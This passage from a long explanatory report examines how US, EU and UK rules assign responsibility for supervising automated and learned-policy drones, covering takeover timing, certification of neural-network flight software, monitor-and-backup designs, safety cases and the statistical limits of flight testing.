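Part 107 also requires the pilot or a visual observer to watch the drone throughout the flight, and to be able to tell where it is, which way it is heading and whether other traffic is near. This gives the pilot a source of information that doesn't depend on the drone. A pilot who can see the drone has a chance of catching a wrong altitude reading like the one on the search-and-rescue flight in 2023, while a supervisor who sees only the ground station may have nothing to compare the reading with.

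The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule and the one-drone rule if it finds that the operation can be safe. Section 107.205 lists the rules the FAA can waive. The list doesn't include 107.19, so a pilot with a waiver for 100 drones is still directly responsible for every one and must be able to direct each. The FAA also can't use a waiver to allow paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight, which delivery companies instead fly under the rules for air carriers.

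An applicant can qualify as a pilot without taking a drone flying test. They must be at least 16 and either pass a written test or, if they already fly crewed aircraft and are up to date with their flight reviews, complete a course. Someone can therefore be legally responsible for taking over, as a last resort, an aircraft they have never flown by hand. In Backman's second study, half the people who came back to fly without help failed to land even once.

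Part 107 adds little about the takeover itself. Section 107.150, on flights over people, comes closest to addressing mode confusion. It allows a drone to qualify for several risk categories, with different modes for each, only if the pilot "cannot inadvertently switch between modes". A similar rule for every flight would have covered the transmitter switch in Chambers's tests that could return control directly to the software.

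### What Part 108 would change

The proposal covers aircraft up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), but many of the delivery and survey drones flying under it would be small. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The remote pilot | The operator, usually a company, which appoints an operations supervisor |
| Who watches the flight | The remote pilot, often with a visual observer | A flight coordinator |
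| Qualification | An FAA remote pilot certificate | No FAA certificate, but usually five hours' experience on that model in the past 12 months |
| How the person intervenes | Any means of directing the drone | Simple commands, such as a new speed, height or heading |
| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | A ratio in the manufacturer's instructions; the FAA reviews plans to fly several drones case by case |

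Under the proposed Part 108, flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene "if necessary", according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means beyond visual line of sight). The operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, including staff training. The FAA's explanation of the proposal, quoted by the trade site DroneXL (2025), describes this supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" safe and secure operation. Part 107 uses almost the same words for the remote pilot, who directs a particular flight, but the Part 108 supervisor would be a manager who might not be following the flight when the drone gets into trouble.

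It is less clear whether anyone would have to monitor the drone. The FAA's summary lists both jobs as requirements for companies that hold a certificate, which riskier operations need. But according to DroneXL, the proposal requires a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. If so, a drone could legally fly with nobody monitoring it, provided the FAA accepted the manufacturer's case for this.

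The proposal would rule out "pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control", so even a coordinator who did watch would have no stick, throttle or joystick. It would permit buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as a change of heading to pass a crane.

Suppose the drone is flying at 15 metres per second and turns 30 degrees. It then moves sideways at 7.5 metres per second and forwards at 13, so it takes about 2.7 seconds to get 20 metres to one side and travels 35 metres forward in that time. If the coordinator takes six seconds to notice, understand and act, the drone also flies 90 metres before the turn, and a joystick wouldn't reduce that distance. The coordinator therefore needs the warning at least 125 metres before the crane, and somewhat earlier because the drone can't turn instantly.

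The manufacturer would set the limit on drones per person. According to the Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, section 108.720 would require the operating instructions to include the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators. A company could choose to give each coordinator far fewer aircraft than that ratio allows. The proposal also limits the total fleet of a company that holds only a permit, the simpler form of approval, to 100 aircraft for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveys and 10 for farming.

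Manufacturers know best how often their aircraft need help, but they have a commercial reason to publish a high ratio of aircraft to coordinators. They also can't know how much of the day a coordinator will spend talking to launch staff or watching crewed traffic. The FAA's case-by-case review would therefore need to examine the coordinator's job as well as the aircraft.

According to the Pilot Institute, the proposed rules would limit duty to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten continuous hours of rest. Wing's six pilots handled dozens of drones comfortably in one-hour sessions, which is weak evidence that pilots could do so through a 14-hour shift.

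### The case for and against removing the joystick

The FAA's main reason, as quoted by DroneXL, is that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease". It attributes this to the industry's increasing reliance on technology, which it says is partly because no one is on board to take charge. The FAA also regards Part 107 as rules for individuals who fly largely by hand, so Part 107 tests their knowledge. Part 108 is meant for organisations with highly automated aircraft, and the FAA proposes a "corporate responsibility model" in which the company must make sure its staff are competent.

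Good evidence supports part of this. People are too slow for most collision avoidance, and manual controls create their own hazards. In one case, a drone climbed to 734 feet because its throttle stick was in the wrong position.

In a review of the public comments, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and numerous operators warned that the proposal would effectively rule out traditional control by a pilot. Their concern is easiest to understand for close work. An inspector may want to move a camera half a metre around a bracket, and the simple commands for speed, height and heading are a clumsy way to do it. Manual control can also remedy some autopilot failures, whereas commanding a new heading doesn't help if the software that has to follow it has failed.

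The objection is strong for inspection and search, where the pilot is usually attending to one drone and flies by hand often enough to stay in practice. It is much weaker for deliveries, because a coordinator with 50 aircraft and five hours' experience on the model would be unlikely to rescue one of them with a joystick. A final rule could reasonably permit manual control for trained pilots on close work while prohibiting it in delivery centres.

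The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, and the industry associations complained that it gave operators who already make these flights no clear way to move from a waiver to Part 108. They asked the FAA for a streamlined route that would recognise those operators' safety records. Without one, a company that has flown by hand for years without incident might need different aircraft and a new approval to continue the same work.

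### Crewed aircraft and the state of the rule

Pilots of crewed aircraft object mainly to the rules on who gives way. A Part 107 drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. They would also yield to any crewed aircraft using an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busy airports, or over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft without equipment to broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone.

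The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members spray crops from a few metres up, warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep right-of-way rules based on how well each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect other aircraft whether or not they broadcast their position. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* notes that the proposal would require such detection only in specific locations.

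A flight coordinator can't make up for the gap. If a spray plane isn't broadcasting its position and the drone has no sensor that can detect it, the plane won't appear on the coordinator's map, and the coordinator will have no reason to issue a command. The plane's pilot would have to spot a small drone in time to give way to it.

The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones (Ryan, 2026). The final rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. Congress had required the FAA to issue it within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December, but *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under review on the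 morning of 8 December. The public won't know whether the final rule keeps the limits on manual control until the FAA publishes it.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's main drone rules, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, define an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies without the remote pilot being able to intervene. This definition applies regardless of how the software works. A drone that follows a simple preprogrammed route and cannot receive commands is autonomous, while one flown by a neural network is automatic if a pilot can redirect it. Under guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, a flight does not become autonomous if it loses the command link by accident.

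EASA doesn't allow autonomous operations in the open category, which covers low-risk flights within sight that need no authorisation. They are possible in the specific category, where the operator normally must assess the risks and get approval, and in the certified category, which covers the riskiest flights. In the specific category, the operator must name a remote pilot for each flight or, if the operation is autonomous, instead properly allocate the pilot's tasks and responsibilities for all phases of the operation. For example, someone still has to check the weather and the airspace, even if nobody can steer the drone after takeoff.

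The United Kingdom kept the EU regulation, including this definition, when it left the EU, and has since amended other parts. In the UK's open category, the pilot must be able to maintain control except when the link fails, so a planned flight without that ability needs authorisation from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Earlier editions of the CAA's main drone guidance, CAP 722, started from the principle that a remote pilot commands every drone. They allowed that one pilot might be responsible for several if the applicant could show that the displays, communications and workload were manageable.

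The European definition is clearer than the American "ability to direct", but it also has no time limit. A supervisor who is busy with another drone and would need three minutes to get to this one still counts as able to intervene under the definition. The flight is therefore classed as automatic, although in practice it is autonomous for those three minutes.

### How SORA gives credit for intervention

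Operators in both the EU and the UK commonly assess these flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator scores the danger to people on the ground and the danger to other aircraft separately. The two scores are then combined into a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator has to supply. Having a person who can intervene may lower the ground score and help the operator meet the requirements for avoiding other aircraft.

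In version 2.5 of the method, for example, a drone up to 1 metre across, flying at no more than 25 metres per second over an area with between 50 and 500 people per square kilometre, starts with a ground score of 4. The score falls to 3 if the crew or the drone's own systems can observe most of the ground below and the drone can steer around people it would otherwise fly over. In airspace with a fairly low chance of meeting other aircraft, that reduction moves the operation from level III to level II.

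SORA allows a pilot or observer to avoid other aircraft by watching the sky. Beyond visual line of sight, it sets requirements for each step of an avoidance manoeuvre. In low-risk airspace, the operator should be able to detect about half of the aircraft that come near. The drone should begin to carry out a command within five seconds of the pilot giving it. A drone that avoids traffic by descending should get down to the height of nearby trees or buildings, or to about 60 feet (18 metres), in less than a minute.

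A drone at 120 metres would have to descend at 1.7 metres per second to meet the one-minute limit. At 1 metre per second, PX4's default limit for manual descent in Position mode, it would take 102 seconds, which is too long. Even a drone that just met the requirement would need an early warning, because a light aircraft closing at 75 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres in a minute and another 375 metres during the five-second delay.

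The five seconds begin when the pilot gives the command, so they exclude the time the pilot takes to notice the aircraft, which varies most, as the Wing test showed. Riskier airspace calls for detecting about 90 per cent of aircraft and a delay of no more than three seconds, also counted from the command. To know whether intervention would work, an operator would have to measure the whole interval from the first sign of the aircraft to the first movement of the drone.

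SORA treats people as a source of risk too. Its safety objectives include protecting the aircraft from pilot error, helping the crew recover from mistakes and checking that the controls suit the people who use them. This is more realistic than treating a supervisor only as a safeguard, because a rushed takeover can create an emergency.

### When the supervisor had authority but no time

Suppose a supervisor is watching 20 drones when one turns towards a crane. The ground station raises an alert four seconds before impact. The supervisor needs six seconds to respond, so the drone hits the crane before the command arrives.

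Under Part 107, the remote pilot is still directly responsible. Section 107.21 lets a pilot break a rule in an emergency that requires immediate action, but it doesn't help a pilot who had no chance to act. The FAA could also consider whether the pilot was careless or reckless. Four seconds is hardly enough time to be either, so the argument would soon turn to what happened before take-off.

Before launch, Part 107 requires the pilot to assess hazards on the ground and make sure that everyone taking part knows the emergency procedures. The pilot must also ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if it goes out of control "for any reason". A supervisor who launched 20 drones past a known crane with no working obstacle detection might well have failed in that duty. A supervisor whose company had assured them that the detection worked would be much less to blame, at least morally.

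Accident investigators also look at how the operator prepared for the flight. In the construction-site case, the NTSB cited the drone operator's failure to call the control tower beforehand. The NTSB doesn't decide legal liability, but its findings show where someone could realistically have prevented the accident.

Keeping one named pilot responsible gives that person a reason to refuse an unsafe launch and stops a company from blaming an accident on its software alone. But an employee in a control room rarely chooses the software, the alert threshold or the number of drones on the screen. If the law holds the supervisor responsible even when the company has made supervision impossible, the company has little reason to hire a second supervisor.

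Part 108 would put more of the duty on the organisation that makes those choices, which seems fairer for large fleets. It could still leave gaps, because the manufacturer would publish the ratio, the operator would staff the shifts, and an outside data company might supply the traffic information. After a collision, each could blame another. The proposed rules also cover duties to the FAA, whereas someone hurt by a drone in the United States would usually seek compensation under state law, often by showing that a person or company had failed to take reasonable care.

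In Britain, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 generally makes the owner of an aircraft liable for damage the aircraft causes on the ground, without proof of negligence. The owner of a crane damaged by a drone wouldn't have to establish whether the supervisor could have pressed a button in time. The Act determines who pays, but a company that has paid may still not know which part of its system to change.

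To decide who is responsible for a failure, investigators should compare the time the supervisor had with the time a trained person needs. If the supervisor had four seconds and a trained person needs six, whoever chose the speed, the route and the alert is responsible. If there was plenty of time, as with the second Amazon drone, investigators should ask what the supervisor knew and whether the supervisor had a command to divert the drone.

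Investigators need records of when the alert appeared, what else the supervisor was doing, when the supervisor sent a command and when the drone obeyed it. The FAA's summary of Part 108 lists the records that operators would keep, including flight paths, mechanical problems and the names of the staff assigned to each flight, but it doesn't list alerts or interventions. If the final rule leaves them out too, a company could keep every required record and still be unable to show whether its flight coordinator had a chance to intervene.

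## Certifying learned flight software and changes of control

Records of alerts and takeovers help investigators after an accident, but a regulator who approves an aircraft before it flies needs evidence that its software will work. For conventional software, developers provide much of that evidence by linking each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. Many small drones don't go through this process, because an aircraft flown under Part 107 doesn't need an airworthiness certificate. Riskier flights may need one, and developers can't link requirements to code and tests in the same way for a learned policy.

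### From a requirement to a line of code

Suppose a drone must always let its supervisor take over from the mission software. Engineers break this down into smaller requirements, such as "stop following mission commands within 0.1 seconds of a takeover signal". A programmer writes the code, and a tester sends the signal during climb, cruise and landing and measures the delay. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. If no requirement explains a line, engineers must justify it or remove it.

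*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, sets out the standards behind this process: ARP4754B for the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A for the safety assessment, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. The safety assessment determines how much evidence each part needs, on a scale from level A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for parts whose failure has no effect on safety. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be appropriate on small drones even for systems that could cause a loss of control.

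### Why a network's weights don't fit

A learned policy for turning a drone away from approaching aircraft could be a small network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output. Even that network has 5,569 adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets them all together, so engineers can't identify which ones produce the turn. The FAA explains that the trained network takes the place of detailed requirements, so designers can't derive those requirements or show that they cover the higher-level ones.

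Engineers can still check that the drone runs exactly the network that came out of training. This check catches copying errors but doesn't show whether the network flies the drone well.

Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help much either. In ordinary software, if no test triggers the low-battery routine, engineers know the routine is unchecked. A neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so one test can run nearly every line and give almost no information about how the network will behave in other situations.

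Engineers also normally list the ways each part can fail, such as a motor stopping or a sensor freezing, and work out the effects. But the FAA warns that nobody may be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. For example, Lee's forest policy was copying its last command, and its accuracy on recorded flights did not reveal this.

The gap is narrower at level D, where DO-178C requires tests against the main software requirements but doesn't require engineers to trace individual lines of code. This makes small drones a sensible place to start, and the FAA calls them ideal for gaining early experience.

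### What regulators and standards bodies propose

EASA, the FAA and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are working on this problem. EASA (2026) gives the dates of its documents in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gives the current target for the joint standard. An NPA is a notice of proposed amendment, EASA's usual way to consult on new rules.

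| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | AI that assists people or acts under their oversight |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, July 2024 | Priorities for approving AI in aircraft, starting with less critical uses |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, November 2025 | AI that assists people or acts under their oversight |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and flights with little or no human intervention |
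| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Fixed models from supervised learning, up to level C |

NPA 2025-07 wouldn't change the rules for drones by itself. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper in its current plan.

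EASA uses learning assurance instead of tracing requirements to code. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes learning assurance as EASA's equivalent of conventional development assurance. The developer first defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which the network must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition also guides the choice of training data. The developer then must show that the data represent those conditions and that the network performs well on separate test data.

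The domain of a policy that people can interrupt should include the interruptions. Training data with two-second interruptions, like Conrad's, don't represent a domain that allows one-minute detours, however many flights the data contain.

The joint standard has a narrower scope. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which the training data contain the right answers. A policy trained with DAgger would probably qualify, because it learns from a pilot's commands. Swift, MonoRace and Conrad's policies would not, because they use reinforcement learning. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a report on the gaps by June 2027.

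Progress on standards and guidance has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee has missed its June 2026 publication target. In its roadmap, the FAA scheduled position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026 but gave no date for formal guidance on how to comply.

### Human oversight and learning in service

EASA has the most detailed expectations for the supervisor. It asks for a workable human role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and it warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal conditions. An applicant who relied on a supervisor to notice a weather report would have to address the long delays reported in the Wing simulator study.

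Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the "sole decision-making authority". This is reasonable for choosing a route or cancelling a flight, but applying it to every decision on a small drone would rule out automatic collision avoidance, which has to act faster than people can.

The FAA wants designers to treat AI as a tool that can't be responsible for anything. As automation takes over a pilot's tasks, responsibility for them shifts to the designer, who must specify what the person still has to do. The FAA would use existing human-factors methods for most problems between people and automation, unless AI introduces a new risk. Handing control back to a policy with memory may well introduce one, because engineers can't safely reset that memory the way they reset a conventional controller's accumulated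 error.

The joint standard leaves human factors out of its first issue, and EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on them. An applicant could therefore meet every objective in the standard without showing that a supervisor can take over in time.

The regulators and the committee agree more closely on learning in service, and hold that the weights should stay fixed. EASA told Halldale that it would not permit learning during certified operations at this stage, and expects developers to retrain offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Each new version of a learned system has to pass its own safety checks. Learning systems might need repeated certification, and the FAA expected research on them to remain at an early stage for more than three years.

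A policy with fixed weights may still behave differently after an interruption, because the interruption can change its memory. Conrad's policy would count as learned AI under the FAA's definition, so tests before release would have to cover how an interruption affects it.

### Certifying the monitor and backup instead

A developer can avoid some of these problems by basing most of the evidence on a monitor and backup that conventional methods can certify. *ML Applications in Unmanned Aviation* argues that this approach suits Europe's risk-based drone rules. A regulator could approve a flight within certain limits, such as a maximum height and a boundary, and a certified monitor would keep the drone inside them whatever the learned software commanded.

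The FAA wants to know whether the monitor's model in this approach is correct, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why the backup isn't always in control if it is safe. The last question is easy to answer if the backup only hovers, because a hovering drone can't complete a delivery. It is harder if the backup can complete the mission, because the learned policy must then offer enough benefit to justify the extra risk.

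The developer still has to test the learned part. A simple formula shows why:

accidents per hour = dangerous situations per hour × chance that the monitor or backup fails

Suppose a policy needs the backup once every 10 hours, and the protection fails one time in 1,000. The drone then has an accident about once every 10,000 hours. If an update makes the policy need the backup every hour, the accident rate rises to about once every 1,000 hours, even though nobody has changed the certified software. The situations the updated policy gets into may also be harder to escape, which would raise the accident rate further.

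The developer has to show that the policy can safely resume control after the backup has flown the drone, and that the policy's software can't delay the monitor by using up time on a shared processor. The monitor also protects only against the dangers it measures, so one that checks height and position will not stop a drone from flying into a crane inside its permitted area.

### A safety case for one takeover

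Evidence about the policy, the backup and the supervisor has to fit into one argument, such as a safety case, which states a claim, the conditions in which it applies, and the evidence for each part. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar et al., 2025) builds safety cases from templates, because writing a new one for every small-drone flight would take too long. Its partial model of pilots, aircraft, missions and weather already has 288,202 valid combinations.

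Under one template, a flight is acceptable if the pilot has a Part 107 certificate and enough flying hours. Another compares the forecast with the drone's limits for wind, temperature and rain. If any piece of evidence fails, the pilot should reconsider the flight or add protection. The weather template is useful, but the pilot template isn't enough for a takeover, because neither a certificate nor hours of manual flying show how quickly someone will react after an hour of watching the drone.

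Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a good way to find the missing hazards, because it covers wrong and badly timed commands as well as broken parts. For each command, the analyst considers what happens if it is missing, wrong, too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to electric passenger aircraft and identified 317 unsafe control actions.

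This example applies those questions to a takeover and a handback, and adds problems that Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues found in their takeover tests. A learned policy flies a multicopter along a survey route at 10 metres per second, and one supervisor watches only this drone. The claim is that the supervisor can take over, fly around a crane and hand back control without the drone hitting anything or leaving its geofence.

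The case covers daylight flights with a working command link, and interruptions of up to a minute. The supervisor gets an alert when the drone is 100 metres from the crane. If the supervisor takes six seconds to respond and the drone then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after 70 metres. If nobody responds, an onboard backup starts braking 14 metres from the crane.

| Hazard | Evidence needed | Assumption that could be wrong |
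|---|---|---|
| The supervisor doesn't take over | Flights towards a soft target in which the supervisor does nothing and the backup stops the drone | The sensor can detect a thin crane cable |
| The supervisor takes over too late | Timed trials with unexpected alerts after long quiet periods | Supervisors at work are as alert as those in the trials |
| The autopilot rejects the takeover, or the drone climbs or drops | Tests with different modes, stick positions and sensor faults, and proof that the onboard computer stops sending commands | The tests include the mistakes that pilots actually make |
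| The supervisor hands back too early | Tests of a software check on the path to the next waypoint | The map shows the crane in the right place |
| The policy flies badly after handback | Matched flights with and without interruptions of up to a minute, including some near obstacles | The simulator reproduces the faults that matter |
| The supervisor keeps control for more than a minute | Tests showing that the policy can't resume and the drone hovers until the supervisor chooses a return or a conventional route | The battery has enough charge for the delay |

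The response time is the hardest part to support. Conventional hazard analysis requires describing how the crew will respond to a failure, but Neogi and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes a traditional pilot who uses the aircraft as a tool. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked SAE committees to deal with the human side more carefully. The industry still has no well-established document on how to validate assumptions about crew response, so a drone company would have to design its own trials and persuade the regulator that they were realistic.

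Combining a supervisor with a backup can also make the case look stronger than it is. Suppose the supervisor responds too late in 1 of 20 encounters and the backup fails in 1 of 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in 1 of 20,000 encounters. But suppose fog hides the crane from both the supervisor's camera and the backup's sensor in 1 of 1,000 encounters. The combined failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, which is 20 times as high. The example covers daylight flights, but it also needs a visibility limit.

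A safety case can include only the hazards that somebody has thought of, which is a strong argument for keeping a capable person involved. Neogi and colleagues cite major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of them, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure to follow. These figures suggest that a takeover procedure should allow actions that its designers didn't foresee, although a remote supervisor might not do as well as those pilots, having less information and perhaps less practice.

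### How much flight testing can prove

Flight tests can reveal hazards that the analysts missed, but a clean record supports a weaker conclusion than people may expect. If failures happen independently at a steady average rate, then:

chance of no failures in *n* hours = e^(−failure rate × *n*)

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 per cent. The failure rate multiplied by *n* is then about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound is:

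failure rate ≤ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but the flights alone can't show that. One failure in those 3,000 hours would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 50 drones flying 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 7.5 days |
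| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 75 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | About 2 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | About 20 years |

The flights also have to resemble the intended operation and use the same software. Strictly, the count restarts with each new version of the policy. An operator can argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid, but this is difficult to argue for a retrained network because training may have changed all its weights.

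Europe's SORA method aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, according to EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). Most drone crashes don't kill anyone, so the crash rate can be higher than that. If 1 crash in 1,000 would cause a death, a rate below one crash per 1,000 hours would meet the target, and 3,000 hours without a crash might be enough to support it. Over a crowd, where perhaps 1 crash in 10 would cause a death, the operator would need 300,000 hours without a crash.

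Even the largest fleets would struggle to show directly that they meet the target. Zipline's 130 million autonomous miles equal about 2.2 million hours of flight at 60 miles per hour. If nobody had died in that time, the upper bound on the death rate would still be about 1.4 per million hours, assuming the aircraft and software never changed.

Ordinary flight hours are especially weak evidence about takeovers. If a supervisor takes over once in 100 hours, the 3,000 clean hours contain only about 30 takeovers, so the upper bound on the chance that a takeover fails is about 10 per cent. If only three of the 30 happened near another aircraft, the bound for those three is 63 per cent. The company might have an excellent overall record but almost no evidence about its most dangerous takeovers. If it then moved to a busier area where supervisors took over every hour, the old failure rate per flight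 hour would no longer apply.

Staging 3,000 takeovers at two minutes each would take 100 hours of flying. If takeovers happen naturally once per 100 hours, waiting for that many would take about 300,000 hours. If all 3,000 staged takeovers succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 takeovers, or 1 failed takeover in 100,000 hours of normal flying. The company would measure how often takeovers happen in normal service and use the staged tests to estimate how often they fail.

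The tests have to include the difficult cases. A team that tested only scheduled interruptions would have missed the weakness of Conrad's dual-memory design at the 2-metre limit. A team would do better to test each kind of takeover separately, run extra tests on rare and dangerous ones, and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in service.

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated drone. A million simulated take-offs wouldn't have revealed the bug that affected about one in seven of Chambers's real take-offs, but twenty real ones would have had about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. A sensible programme would use simulation to search for failures and real flights to check that the simulator isn't missing common ones.

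Human reactions are the most expensive part to test. A supervisor who expects a takeover every two minutes isn't surprised by it, so a schedule that is efficient for testing the aircraft doesn't test the supervisor well. If each participant can face four convincing surprises a day, 3,000 trials take 750 participant-days. A company that can afford only 100 trials can show only that the chance of a late takeover is below 3 per cent, even if every participant responds in time. That may be good enough if the drone safely hovers when nobody responds, but it is far too weak if the supervisor is the only protection against a crash.
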